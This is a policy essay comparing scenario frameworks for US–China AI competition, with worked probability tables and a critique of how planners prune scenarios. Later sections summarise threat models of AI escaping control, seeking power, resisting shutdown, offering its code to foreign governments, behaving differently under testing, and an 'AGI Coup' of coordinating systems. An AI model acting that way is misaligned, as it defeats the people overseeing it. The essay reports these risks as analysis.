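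IAPS also reviews reasons to doubt that argument, and some evidence counts against it. Jacquelyn Schneider concluded from experiments and wargames that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to cause a preemptive attack, according to Amer Alnajar's review of a book on AI and geopolitics edited by Hal Brands. A quiet American lead may therefore be less dangerous than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. An announced attempt to keep China out is more worrying, because it would give Chinese leaders a reason to be angry. Brands calls American advantage the "bedrock of stability", but an advantage that lasts only months would provide little stability.

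Strengthening defences is the better use of the time, though some defences also look like threats. A missile shield that stopped every Chinese warhead would weaken China in a way that repairing software does not, because China could no longer deter a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues list such a shield among the things analysts fear AI could make possible. Washington could reassure Beijing by concentrating on cyber defence and biosecurity and by sharing some of the results.

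Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote *AI 2040*, opposes guarding a lead. In a discussion published by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, he says other companies and countries should be able to catch up, since a monopoly would give a few chief executives, or perhaps one president, enormous power. A leader who follows this advice gives up the least in World Four, where rivals would catch up soon anyway.

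### Worlds Five and Six: hard copying without superintelligence

AI meets limits in the remaining worlds, and none of them calls for emergency measures. World Five, where copying is hard and China is racing, is a "grinding innovation race". The government should support research steadily and back it with a long-term industrial policy for robotics and advanced manufacturing. It should also expect investors to misjudge the limits, either declaring a bubble too soon or spending long after the technology has matured.

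Researchers disagree about where those limits are. Sullivan told PBS that some expect large language models to unlock robotics and self-driving cars, while others think progress in the physical world needs "world models", which map the surroundings instead of predicting the next word. He would invest in both. This is sensible in World Five, where the likely winner is the country that finds the next useful method after the current one slows down.

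Safety work shifts from loss of control to the misuse of AI in biology, cyberattacks and war. Export controls still slow China, but they must not hinder American companies abroad. Sullivan and Feldman want American systems widely adopted early, at home and in other countries, because even models behind the frontier can win huge markets when they are cheap and easy to integrate.

In World Six, China is not racing, and the United States has a comfortable lead. The United States can use AI to develop medicines, expand education and revive struggling industries, with more attention to safety and accountability. It gives partners access to its models, data and infrastructure but keeps critical parts at home. It spreads its systems carefully instead of as fast as possible.

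That last piece of advice conflicts with the warning about cheap models in World Five. In World Six, China still concentrates on applications and on turning American breakthroughs into inexpensive products. If models behind the frontier can win huge markets, China could win them here too while America was being careful. Washington could move slowly with its most capable systems, but it would still need a cheap, safe product for countries that might otherwise buy from China.

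### World Seven: a contest over diffusion

World Seven combines bounded AI with easy copying and a racing China. Neither the United States nor China can keep an advance to itself for long, so each gains by putting AI into use faster than the other. Sullivan and Feldman would make the spread of American AI a core part of foreign policy. They barely mention sales abroad in their policy for World One.

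Sullivan describes how China already sells developing countries telecommunications equipment, cloud services, surveillance systems and payment platforms as a package, with low-cost financing. Sullivan and Feldman fear that countries that depend on Chinese models would be open to spying and influence operations. They want to give more money and a broader mandate to the Development Finance Corporation, a US government agency that invests abroad, so it can help American and allied companies build data centres, networks and systems adapted to each region.

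Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the present competition similarly. It distinguishes a race to a benchmark, an arms race, a race to innovate and a "platform race" to attract the most users and developers. Benchmark leaders change every month and gain no lasting advantage. It argues that the United States is investing in the first two races, while China increasingly competes in the other two. That American strategy would be most mistaken in World Seven.

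Companies can still make money when AI models are easy to copy, but what they can sell changes. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu earns more than 60 percent of its revenue from helping businesses deploy AI, and that Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to attract cloud customers. Competitors can copy a model more easily than they can win its customers. The article criticises Washington for focusing on chip exports and neglecting the gap in deployment.

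Secrecy brings little benefit in World Seven, so Sullivan and Feldman suggest open-sourcing or widely licensing safe versions of key systems, while ensuring that these run on American or allied platforms. A licence can require this, but anyone who downloads published weights can run them on Chinese chips and might also remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights would win more users than licensing access through American data centres but give Washington less control, so the government would have to decide which it needs more for each system.

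Export controls might even do harm in World Seven. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to countries such as Malaysia. In World One, that is a reasonable burden because it closes a route to China. In World Seven, a Malaysian data centre that waits months for a licence may choose a Chinese supplier, and China can copy the American models regardless.

Sullivan and Feldman still want the United States to innovate at least as fast as China, to protect its cybersecurity, biosecurity and military advantages. But America could also follow fast by copying others' breakthroughs, an option they consider only in World Three. It deserves more attention in World Seven, where missing a breakthrough does less harm and private investors are again reluctant to pay. One compromise would be to stay at the frontier in cyber and biological defence, where even a few months' delay is dangerous,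 and let others go first in other fields.

### World Eight: an ordinary technology

World Eight is the same as World Seven, except that China is not racing. AI resembles earlier technologies such as 5G networks, where deployment and scale mattered most. American companies lead in innovation, but others copy them, so private money for large frontier projects is hard to find. The security argument for public money is also weaker. Investment follows expected sales, and open-source models probably dominate. Washington's task is to make trusted American and allied systems the standard infrastructure for global industry before China can offer a cheap alternative.

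### What reverses each policy

Governments usually argue about one policy at a time, and agencies rarely face only one contest. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and the armed forces, and to shape the world's technology. For each policy, the table gives the conditions that change Sullivan and Feldman's advice.

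| Policy | Strongest case | Weakest or opposite case | What reverses the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier spending | World One: national mobilisation | World Four: some reason to hold back. World Eight: spending follows sales | Whether China is racing |
| Export controls | World One: as tight as officials can enforce | World Seven: little benefit and possible harm | How easy copying is, and why |
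| Secrecy or open release | World One: military-style secrecy | World Seven: open release or wide licensing | Easy copying, if AI is also bounded |
| Agreements with China | Worlds One and Three: restraint and limits on proliferation | Worlds Five to Eight: no agreement proposed | Whether superintelligence is possible |
| Diffusion abroad | World Seven: a core part of foreign policy | Worlds Two and Six: selective access | Hard copying together with a China that is not racing |
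| Safety and resilience | All worlds | None | Nothing reverses it, but the main danger changes |

When two worlds differ only in whether China races, the recommended spending differs too, and the advice is more urgent if it does. Whether superintelligence is possible determines the scale of the recommended effort, from national mobilisation in World One to steady support in World Five.

Copying is easy in both World Three and World Seven, but only World Seven calls for open release, because its AI stays bounded. In World Three, publishing a superintelligence would give it to terrorists as well as customers. An official who favours open models therefore has to believe both that secrecy will fail and that AI will stay bounded.

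The United States can take its time and be selective about diffusion only when copying is hard and China is not racing, as in Worlds Two and Six. If either condition fails, a competitor may soon have something good enough to sell, so Sullivan and Feldman tell Washington to move early in Worlds Four, Five, Seven and Eight.

### What is useful almost everywhere

Some investments, such as computing power, keep their value in nearly all eight worlds. Computing power is used to train frontier models in World One and to serve customers in World Seven. Even in World Eight, where a model may be free to download, running it takes computing power. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to Foreign Affairs.

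Energy is America's weaker point. Sullivan told PBS that China's capacity to generate electricity for data centres is unmatched. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, lists other limits on growth, including a shortage of electricians and the ability of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of investment in five years. New power plants and transmission lines are a safer purchase than specialised AI chips, because factories and homes could use the electricity even if AI disappointed.

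Elite engineers and data scientists are scarce, numbering in the hundreds according to the same paper. Sullivan wants immigration rules that bring such people to the United States and let them stay. They could work on superintelligence, cheaper models or robots, so the policy does not depend on knowing which will matter most.

Allies are also useful in every world, but for different reasons. In World One, the United States needs them to enforce export controls. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Mallaby names the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and the British chip designer Arm as European strengths. In World Seven, allies are partners and customers. So Washington could ask a Dutch company to give up Chinese sales in World One and ask the Dutch government to buy American AI in World Seven. Sullivan thinks the Trump administration has damaged cooperation with allies and that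 repairing it could take years, which is a reason to start repairing it before anyone knows which request Washington will make first.

Risk management has the broadest case. Sullivan told PBS that early trains ran slowly until government and industry agreed on basic rules, and that common signals and tracks then let them go faster. The comparison works well in Worlds Five to Eight, where businesses and armed forces are more likely to adopt AI they can trust. It is less convincing in World One, where a country that pauses to make superintelligence safe might give a foreign rival a permanent advantage, a risk that railway companies waiting for signals did not face. Safety may cause delay in that world, and leaders would have to be willing to accept it, even if it is worthwhile.

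## Which combinations can occur together

Giving the eight worlds equal rows in a table makes them look equally likely. Sullivan and Feldman don't say that they are, and they want officials to estimate the odds of each. But those estimates can depend on how someone divides up the future. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, a paper on how analysts ask people for probabilities, found a bias towards giving every listed event the same chance. A planner who asks whether AI will reach superintelligence, yes or no, would be drawn towards 50 percent. A planner who instead lists three paths, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, would be drawn towards 33 percent for the take-off, despite knowing no more about AI. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment on the same bias, supported the effect but found that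 it depended more on context than expected.

In scenario planning, a scenario is plausible if it can happen at all, and planners treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, *Polyscene*, 2026). This convention makes it easier to mistakenly treat the scenarios as equally probable.

The answers to the three questions are clearly related. Even odds on each question are defensible, but they would give each of the eight worlds a probability of 12.5 percent only if the answers were unrelated.

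### How the answers affect each other

*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), a report for British policymakers, advises planners in its glossary to choose axes that are independent of each other, but an annex describes how each of the report's uncertainties affects the others. Both can be right, because "independent" has two meanings. Axes have to be separate questions, so that answering one does not settle another by definition. They can still be statistically dependent, so that learning one answer changes the odds of the others.

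Superintelligence would give China more reason to race. The Office also expects more capable AI to drive an arms race, though it adds that very capable systems could lead countries to cooperate.

The link between superintelligence and catching up is less certain. The Office thinks that very capable AI would probably come from companies with vast amounts of data and computing power, so few companies would control it. Slower progress, it thinks, might let open-weight models catch up. But it also notes that the gap between open and closed models has shrunk during a period of rapid progress. AI that speeds up research could also speed up copying.

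Rivalry can also make superintelligence less likely, at least for a while. In Open Frontier, one of the Office's five scenarios, conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips, and AI progress slows after 2028.

### An example with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a planner gives superintelligence a probability of 0.5. The planner thinks catching up will be hard with probability 0.6 if superintelligence arrives and 0.4 if it does not. The chance that China races depends on both answers:

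| AI progress | Catching up | Chance that China races |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | 0.8 |
| Superintelligence | Easy | 0.6 |
| Bounded and jagged | Hard | 0.4 |
| Bounded and jagged | Easy | 0.2 |

The planner finds the probability of a world by multiplying the probabilities of its three answers, each conditional on the answers before it. In World One, superintelligence arrives, catching up is hard and China races, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. World Two is the same except that China does not race, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06. The next table shows the probabilities of all eight worlds in percent. Its last column reverses one assumption, so that catching up is hard with probability 0.4 if superintelligence arrives and 0.6 if it does not.

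| World | Answers | Unrelated | Linked | Linked, with catch-up reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence, hard, racing | 12.5 | 24 | 16 |
| Two | Superintelligence, hard, not racing | 12.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Three | Superintelligence, easy, racing | 12.5 | 12 | 18 |
| Four | Superintelligence, easy, not racing | 12.5 | 8 | 12 |
| Five | Bounded, hard, racing | 12.5 | 8 | 12 |
| Six | Bounded, hard, not racing | 12.5 | 12 | 18 |
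| Seven | Bounded, easy, racing | 12.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Eight | Bounded, easy, not racing | 12.5 | 24 | 16 |

Every question still has even odds in all three columns. In the "Linked" column, for instance, China races in Worlds One, Three, Five and Seven, and 24 + 12 + 8 + 6 = 50 percent. Asked the three questions separately, this planner would answer "50 percent" each time. Multiplying those answers would put World One at 12.5 percent, about half of what the planner believes. Worlds One and Eight, which differ on every axis, together have 48 percent, compared with 25 percent if the answers were multiplied.

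Knowing one answer now also helps the planner estimate the others. If the planner learns that China is racing, only the odd-numbered worlds remain, which hold 50 points in total. The worlds where superintelligence arrives hold 36 of those points, so its probability rises from 50 to 72 percent. This inference is sound only if China's choice reflects evidence about AI that the planner has not already counted. If Chinese leaders are racing for prestige, or because of a false rumour, the planner learns nothing about the technology from their decision.

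In the last column, superintelligence makes copying easier instead of harder, which lowers World One from 24 to 16 percent and raises World Three from 12 to 18 percent. Two officials could give identical answers to all three questions but, because they differ on this one link, disagree about whether to prepare for a contest at the frontier or for superintelligence that spreads.

### How Britain went from 32 combinations to five

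Planners with only eight combinations can estimate a probability for each. Those with hundreds usually delete some by checking answers two at a time, as analysts did in the Swedish shelter study. Ritchey gives three grounds for rejecting a pair: the two answers may contradict each other by definition, be highly implausible in practice, or conflict with a norm. Planners should use the third ground carefully and label it clearly. In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015), Ritchey adds that the check tests whether the concepts are clear, because people who argue over whether two answers can coexist often mean different things by one of them.

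The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) used this method. The Office began in 2023 with 27 uncertainties and grouped them under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. It then defined two extreme outcomes for 2030 under each heading. For capability, the low extreme was a system that responds when called on, under human oversight, and the high extreme was an early artificial general intelligence that can improve itself and set its own goals. The Office called using two extremes an "unrealistically binary simplification" but needed it to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

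Five two-way questions give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Their ten outcomes form 40 pairs across different questions. Each pair occurs in eight combinations, so rejecting a few pairs eliminates many combinations. The Office checked whether the outcomes in each pair could occur together, which left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, and the Office wrote a full story for each to add the detail that the combinations lacked.

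The vote removed eight futures that had already passed the consistency check, so their absence from the published set is not evidence that they are implausible. The Office also deliberately left out any largely favourable future, because the scenarios assume no new action by the British government and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require some.

In June 2026 the Office published an update with six uncertainties, because it now treated job loss and AI use separately. It replaced the two extremes for each uncertainty with a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. It again published five scenarios, including a new, more hopeful one called Augmented Growth.

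| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 does not mean zero. Even in Slow Burn, AI in 2030 is much more capable than it was in 2026.

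The update corrected at least one inconsistency from the first round. The earlier version of Transformation Economy had a moderate adoption score of 3, although AI was replacing workers on a large scale. The Office raised the score to 5 because many firms would have to adopt AI before so many people could lose their jobs.

But the update also left the set without a scenario that combines the highest capability with wide access. The 2024 set included Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which developers release highly capable open-source models. The Office merged it into Take-Off, where notable developers have stopped publishing weights, and lowered the capability of its other open-access scenario from 3 to 1. In Take-Off, China is close behind the United States, but the best systems stay out of public hands. An official who relied on the new set would not test a policy against anything quite like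 the all-out proliferation of World Three.

### How the Centre for Future Generations started with 512

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a larger grid between August 2024 and April 2025. It listed 25 factors and kept nine. It dropped factors that mattered mainly through their effect on another factor, such as public backlash, and those that mostly followed from another, such as job losses. It then turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question with a precise definition. AI research counts as automated when AI agents could speed up the whole process at least threefold, even if nobody uses them that way. A powerful open-weight model is one with public weights that took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train.

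Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and it describes four that it removed:

- an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research
- a developer with a clear lead over everyone while America's lead over China is narrow, unless there is a multilateral safety agreement
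- powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse
- no reliable method of aligning advanced AI, in futures without automated AI research

Each pair occurs in 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, and the triplet occurs in 64. Some combinations break several rules, so the four rules together remove 302 and leave 210. The Centre therefore did most of its narrowing in the next step, where it grouped similar futures into about ten and judged which ones policymakers most needed to see.

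Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, then commented on drafts. They influenced the choice of futures mainly in the arms-race scenario. The Centre had assumed that such a race would lead to acute conflict, but the experts persuaded it that a long standoff was also possible, so it wrote an ending for each. The published set, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. It introduces them with only two questions: whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. The Centre started with 512 combinations, but these two questions give readers something close to Shell's old two-by-two grid.

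The Government Office for Science put the likelihood of its scenarios outside the scope of its project, and the Centre considered estimating likelihoods for its own but decided against it. A reader given five scenarios of similar length may well assume that each has a 20 percent chance.

### Can there be a race without superintelligence?

The Centre for Future Generations calls an arms race without automated AI research unrealistic, because governments would probably not make AI a top security priority without the exponential gains that such research brings. This would apparently rule out Sullivan and Feldman's Worlds Five and Seven, in which China races even though AI stays bounded. In Plateau, which shows what the Centre expects instead, developers run short of high-quality training data, talk of an arms race fades, and by early 2027 both governments treat AI for cyber operations as one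 priority among many.

Much of the disagreement comes from how racing is defined. The Centre counts an arms race only if both governments launch big projects, such as investing more than $10 billion or nationalising companies, in pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage. Sullivan and Feldman ask only whether China is racing, which it can be even if the US government does little and nobody expects a decisive advantage.

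The technical thresholds also differ, since AI can make research three times as fast without producing superintelligence. If AI made research four times as fast and progress then levelled off, the Centre's framework would allow for an arms race, and Sullivan and Feldman would place that future in World Five or World Seven. The two frameworks conflict only if AI never speeds up research threefold and both governments still run enormous projects to gain a decisive advantage.

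That threshold was not far away in late 2026. METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic, which fell short of the threshold. The estimate also covered only well-specified tasks, while the Centre's definition covers the whole research process.

Within the narrower area of conflict, the Centre's rule is too strict, because governments act on what they expect a technology to do. The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb test. A government that expects automated research in 2028 has reason to spend heavily in 2026, so an arms race can happen even if the automation never arrives. Open Frontier also comes close to the combination that the Centre rejected. The scenario has rival American and Chinese blocs and frequent state cyberattacks, and the Government Office for Science gives it the lowest score for capability and a 2 for cooperation. The scale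 measures cooperation, so the score does not prove that there is a race, but the scenario shows that another panel of experts could imagine intense rivalry over slow-moving AI.

The Centre has a better argument about how long such a race would last. Frontier training is expensive, and leaders who wanted a decisive advantage would find the cost harder to justify after several years without a breakthrough. China would need other reasons to keep racing in World Five, such as export sales, cyber defence or weapons that improve slightly every year.

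The best evidence would be how Washington and Beijing acted during a real slowdown. If frontier models hardly improved for two years and both governments kept paying for larger training runs, the Centre would have to restore the combination it had excluded. If they moved the money to robots, factories and public services instead, its rule would look right. Before any slowdown, analysts can look at how officials justify their budgets. Spending that officials defend only with the promise of superintelligence probably can't survive a plateau, while spending on cyber defence can.

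Until such evidence exists, Worlds Five and Seven should get lower odds rather than be removed. Their combined probability in the worked example is already 14 percent, compared with 25 percent if the answers were unrelated.

### What pruning can remove

Deleting a combination changes the forecast, because its probability has to go to the combinations that remain. If the planner in the example removes Worlds Five and Seven, 86 percentage points are left. Scaling these up to 100 raises the probability of superintelligence from 50 to 58 percent (50 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.58), although the planner has learned nothing about AI. The planner could instead keep superintelligence at 50 percent by moving the 14 points to Worlds Six and Eight, but the chance that China races then falls from 50 to 36 percent. A planner who deletes worlds without mentioning probabilities still has to accept one of these changes or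 a mixture of them.

The larger danger is circular reasoning. Planners build scenarios to test what they and their colleagues take for granted, but the same people decide which futures are believable enough to keep. The futures that would surprise them most are the easiest to reject. In 1972, oil executives might have voted to reject Wack's scenario of a disruption to the oil supply.

The Centre acknowledges that people judge plausibility differently, and it brought in outside experts to look for blind spots. The release of competitive open-weight models by DeepSeek and Alibaba still exposed one, and the Centre then gave Take-off a new ending in which more developers around the world share the frontier.

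Pruning scenarios can decide the result of a test in advance, as the Centre's rule about open-weight models shows. To keep the number of scenarios manageable, the Centre dropped futures that have powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, though it says such a future is not unlikely. If a minister used the remaining scenarios to judge a ban on these models, the ban would look good every time, because every remaining future with powerful open-weight models also includes large-scale misuse. The minister would never see the case in which a ban does the most harm for the least benefit.

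Another rule may have removed some futures in which China wins, probably by accident. The Centre defines America's lead as narrow when the top American developer is less than one year ahead of the top Chinese one. Read literally, that includes cases where the American developer is behind. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone else, there would be both a clear front-runner and a "narrow" American lead, and the Centre removed that pair of answers wherever there is no multilateral agreement. Its explanation of the rule also describes a narrow lead as one of at least a year, the reverse of its definition. A slip like this can remove dozens of the 512 combinations without anyone noticing.

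People who use a finished set of scenarios may narrow it further. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care tested its policies against only three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and saw its main question as how the country would use it. This let the department study three futures closely, but a health plan that passed all three tests could still fail if AI progress slowed.

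Software can reduce reliance on a panel's imagination. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program that generates every outcome it can reach within a set number of events, without ranking them by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage. In one test they gave it the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. The 15 pairs of countries allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns of war and peace. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight stories. Across these stories, five pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that actually went to war by January 2026.

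The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers designed the program after those wars had begun and knew what it should find. The program can also produce only the futures that its designers' rules allow. In a second test, on shipping, it found the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Such software applies its designers' assumptions more evenly than a workshop would, but its results still depend on them.

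Planners can limit the harm from removing combinations by recording why they removed each one. They can permanently drop a combination that contradicts itself, but one that a panel merely found implausible should stay on a list so that someone with different views can argue for it. A combination that the panel found irrelevant may matter a great deal to the next user.

None of the eight worlds in Sullivan and Feldman's matrix needs to be removed, since eight are few enough to keep and none contradicts itself. World Two comes closest to a contradiction. Any two of its answers are believable together, but all three require China not to race even though superintelligence is possible and latecomers will struggle to catch up. China would probably start racing once America made the breakthrough, so World Two may last only until then. A planner can allow for that by giving it an end date.

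## What the three questions leave out

World Two may end when China starts racing, but it could also end if the United States loses control of its own superintelligence, which none of the three questions covers. Sullivan and Feldman partly concede this. They write that if it becomes apparent that superintelligence is within reach, the prospect of bounded AI will become irrelevant, and a new axis could distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence.

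The choice of questions affects which policies stand out. All three of Sullivan and Feldman's questions bear on who leads and for how long, so a policy that protects a lead, such as chip controls, looks essential in some worlds and nearly pointless in others. Work on keeping AI under control is worth doing in all eight worlds, but knowing this gives officials little help in deciding when to put that work ahead of speed.

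*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A matrix about leads focuses discussion on that advantage and gives less attention to the drawbacks of haste.

### World Two without control

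"Beneficial or dangerous" combines the question of whether people can control a superintelligence with the question of whether the results are good. A government could control its system perfectly and use it to oppress people, while an uncontrolled system might happen to treat people well. The remedies also differ, since better alignment research will not stop a government from misusing a system it controls. Control is the more useful axis because a government can study it before the outcome is known.

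If the United States cannot control its superintelligence, its lead in World Two mostly means that it reaches the danger first. Rendall and colleagues explain that the system could harm people without hating them, as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for instance by consuming resources they need. Gaining power and surviving would help it achieve almost any goal, so it would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

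The difficulty of copying an AI offers less protection if that AI escapes. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. Those governments would still need chips, but they would have the know-how that rivals in World Two lack. A loss of control could therefore make catching up easier and push World Two towards the proliferation of World Three.

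Adding control to the matrix changes much of the advice for World Two:

| Decision | If the United States can control superintelligence | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Develop it steadily and slow down when safety work falls behind | Stop short of superintelligence until control improves |
| Allies | Give them secure access | Withhold the system but share evidence of the danger |
| The lead | Protect it and use it to shape the world order | Spend it on safety research |
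| Safety methods | Share them selectively | Share them with China too, unless they would speed up its progress |

In Sullivan and Feldman's version of World Two, a large lead leaves room for restraint. If control is missing, restraint becomes the main policy.

A small calculation shows why. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, and assume racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose America would certainly win if it raced. Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average.

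Suppose America would still win safely with probability *q* if it paused. Otherwise a rival wins by racing, with the same 15 percent risk to everyone, so pausing is worth *q* − 0.15(1 − *q*)*C*. Pausing is better when *C* is greater than (0.85 − *q*) ÷ (0.15*q*).

| Chance of still winning after a pause | How bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to be better |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | No worse than losing safely |
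| 70 percent | More than 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good |
| 50 percent | More than 4.7 times as bad as a safe win is good |

When no rival is close and copying is hard, America's chance of still winning after a pause should be high, so the case for pausing is strong even for a leader who cares mostly about winning. That case weakens as the rival gets closer. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when a cautious leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. World Two could turn into that if Beijing noticed the pause and changed its mind.

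Both the calculation and their model assume that a pause makes development safe, but a pause that produces no better methods of control only postpones the risk.

Officials may also struggle to tell which half of World Two they are in. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of control. The researchers also warn that apparent success with AGI could make governments complacent about what comes next.

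Experts disagree enough to make control a real uncertainty. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Sullivan and Feldman propose waiting to ask about control until superintelligence is clearly within reach, but that would leave little time to act on the answer. Replacing the first axis now would be premature because progress might still level off. It would be better to ask about control only in Worlds One to Four. This would split those four worlds into eight, making twelve in total with the four bounded worlds.

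### Beliefs that do not fit the matrix

Sullivan and Feldman hope that placing each side's argument on the matrix will show whether people disagree about policies or about the future they assume. But the matrix misclassifies one of the most important disagreements about AI.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company with superintelligence to gain an overwhelming military and economic advantage. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, which would probably lead to human extinction or permanent subjugation. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the basic structure of the economy or the system of separate states.

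The first two groups largely agree about the pace and extent of AI progress. Both could say that superintelligence is coming, that catching up will be hard and that China is racing, which puts them both in World One. Yet one might recommend a Manhattan Project and the other a halt, because one expects researchers to solve the problem of control in time and the other doesn't. They therefore disagree about the future as well as policy, but the matrix places them in the same future.

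The replacement doctrine is hard to fit onto Sullivan and Feldman's first axis, which links very capable AI to a break with history, and limits on AI to less dramatic change. Amadori and colleagues place essays by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in the replacement group, although both men expect dramatic progress. Someone who thinks AI will automate most jobs while states and markets carry on much as before has no obvious place on the axis.

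Such a person may care most about policies that barely feature in the eight worlds, such as taxing capital more and labour less. Amadori and colleagues describe one worry, the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries that depend on oil. If the owners of AI can produce wealth without workers, rulers have less reason to educate people or respect their freedoms, and this could happen whether or not China is racing.

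Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between these doctrines. Amodei, for example, has put the risk of catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, at 10 to 25 percent. This is another reason to use an axis for control, because a planner can assign odds to its answers instead of choosing one doctrine.

*Five Worlds of AI*, an earlier attempt by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, handles outcomes better. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. Futurama and AI-Dystopia make similar technical assumptions, but AI reduces poverty in Futurama, while in AI-Dystopia it brings mass surveillance and job losses and enriches a tiny elite. In the other two worlds, AI improves itself beyond human control, and it either looks after people (Singularia) or wipes them out (Paperclipalypse).

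Sullivan and Feldman's first axis roughly separates the first three of these worlds from the last two. It does not separate Futurama from Dystopia or Singularia from Paperclipalypse, and most of people's hopes and fears about AI concern those differences. Aaronson and Barak therefore discuss different policies for different worlds. To keep Futurama from becoming Dystopia, they want antitrust and open-science rules that stop a few companies or governments from concentrating power. If Paperclipalypse is coming, they think anything short of the most draconian regulation might be futile.

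But their worlds do not distinguish between a China that races and one that waits, or between easy and hard copying, so an official deciding on chip exports would learn much more from Sullivan and Feldman.

### Who builds AI and who commands it

RAND's eight scenarios start from how many actors develop AGI. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, interviewed 26 people, including AI researchers and former policymakers, who regularly named the centralisation of development as an important influence on geopolitics. The RAND team crossed two degrees of centralisation with four outcomes:

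| Outcome | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The New '90s, AI finds weaknesses in computer networks much more easily than it repairs them, so the US government takes direct control of AI development, in close partnership with American companies. Foreign developers fall more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. American economic and military power grows, and the US government decides who gets access.

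The AGI Coup also begins with a few rich developers, but they rush. Their systems learn to coordinate, pursue their own goals and become so essential that people cannot turn them off, even after noticing that something is wrong. The New '90s assumes that alignment succeeds, while The AGI Coup assumes that it fails. The two halves of World Two differ in much the same way, and Sullivan and Feldman's three questions would not distinguish The New '90s from The AGI Coup.

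The Corked Bottle adds a possibility that Sullivan and Feldman leave out. After an AI accident damages critical infrastructure, the United States and China sign a treaty to restrict AGI, and then both quietly evade it. Progress is limited, as in Worlds Five to Eight, but by a political decision. Unlike a technical plateau, the treaty would require Washington to have inspectors and a plan for its collapse.

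RAND's grid is worse for testing policies, though, because its second axis is an outcome. If a scenario already specifies that the United States gains power, an official cannot use it to find out whether export controls would help cause that. Pavel and colleagues did not set out to rank policies. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and acknowledge that the two axes influence each other.

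Centralisation is also partly a choice, as Sullivan and Feldman recognise in World One. Where the US government can choose how centralised AI development is, centralisation is a policy to test in every world. It is uncertain only where it depends on technology, for example if a cheaper training method suddenly lets dozens of groups build AGI.

Even if there were a single American project, it could be unclear who commands it. Sullivan and Feldman note that company and national interests can diverge, since some companies would like to put their training centres overseas, where rules are looser and energy is cheaper. Yet in most of the eight worlds, the United States leads, restrains itself or shares access as if it were one actor.

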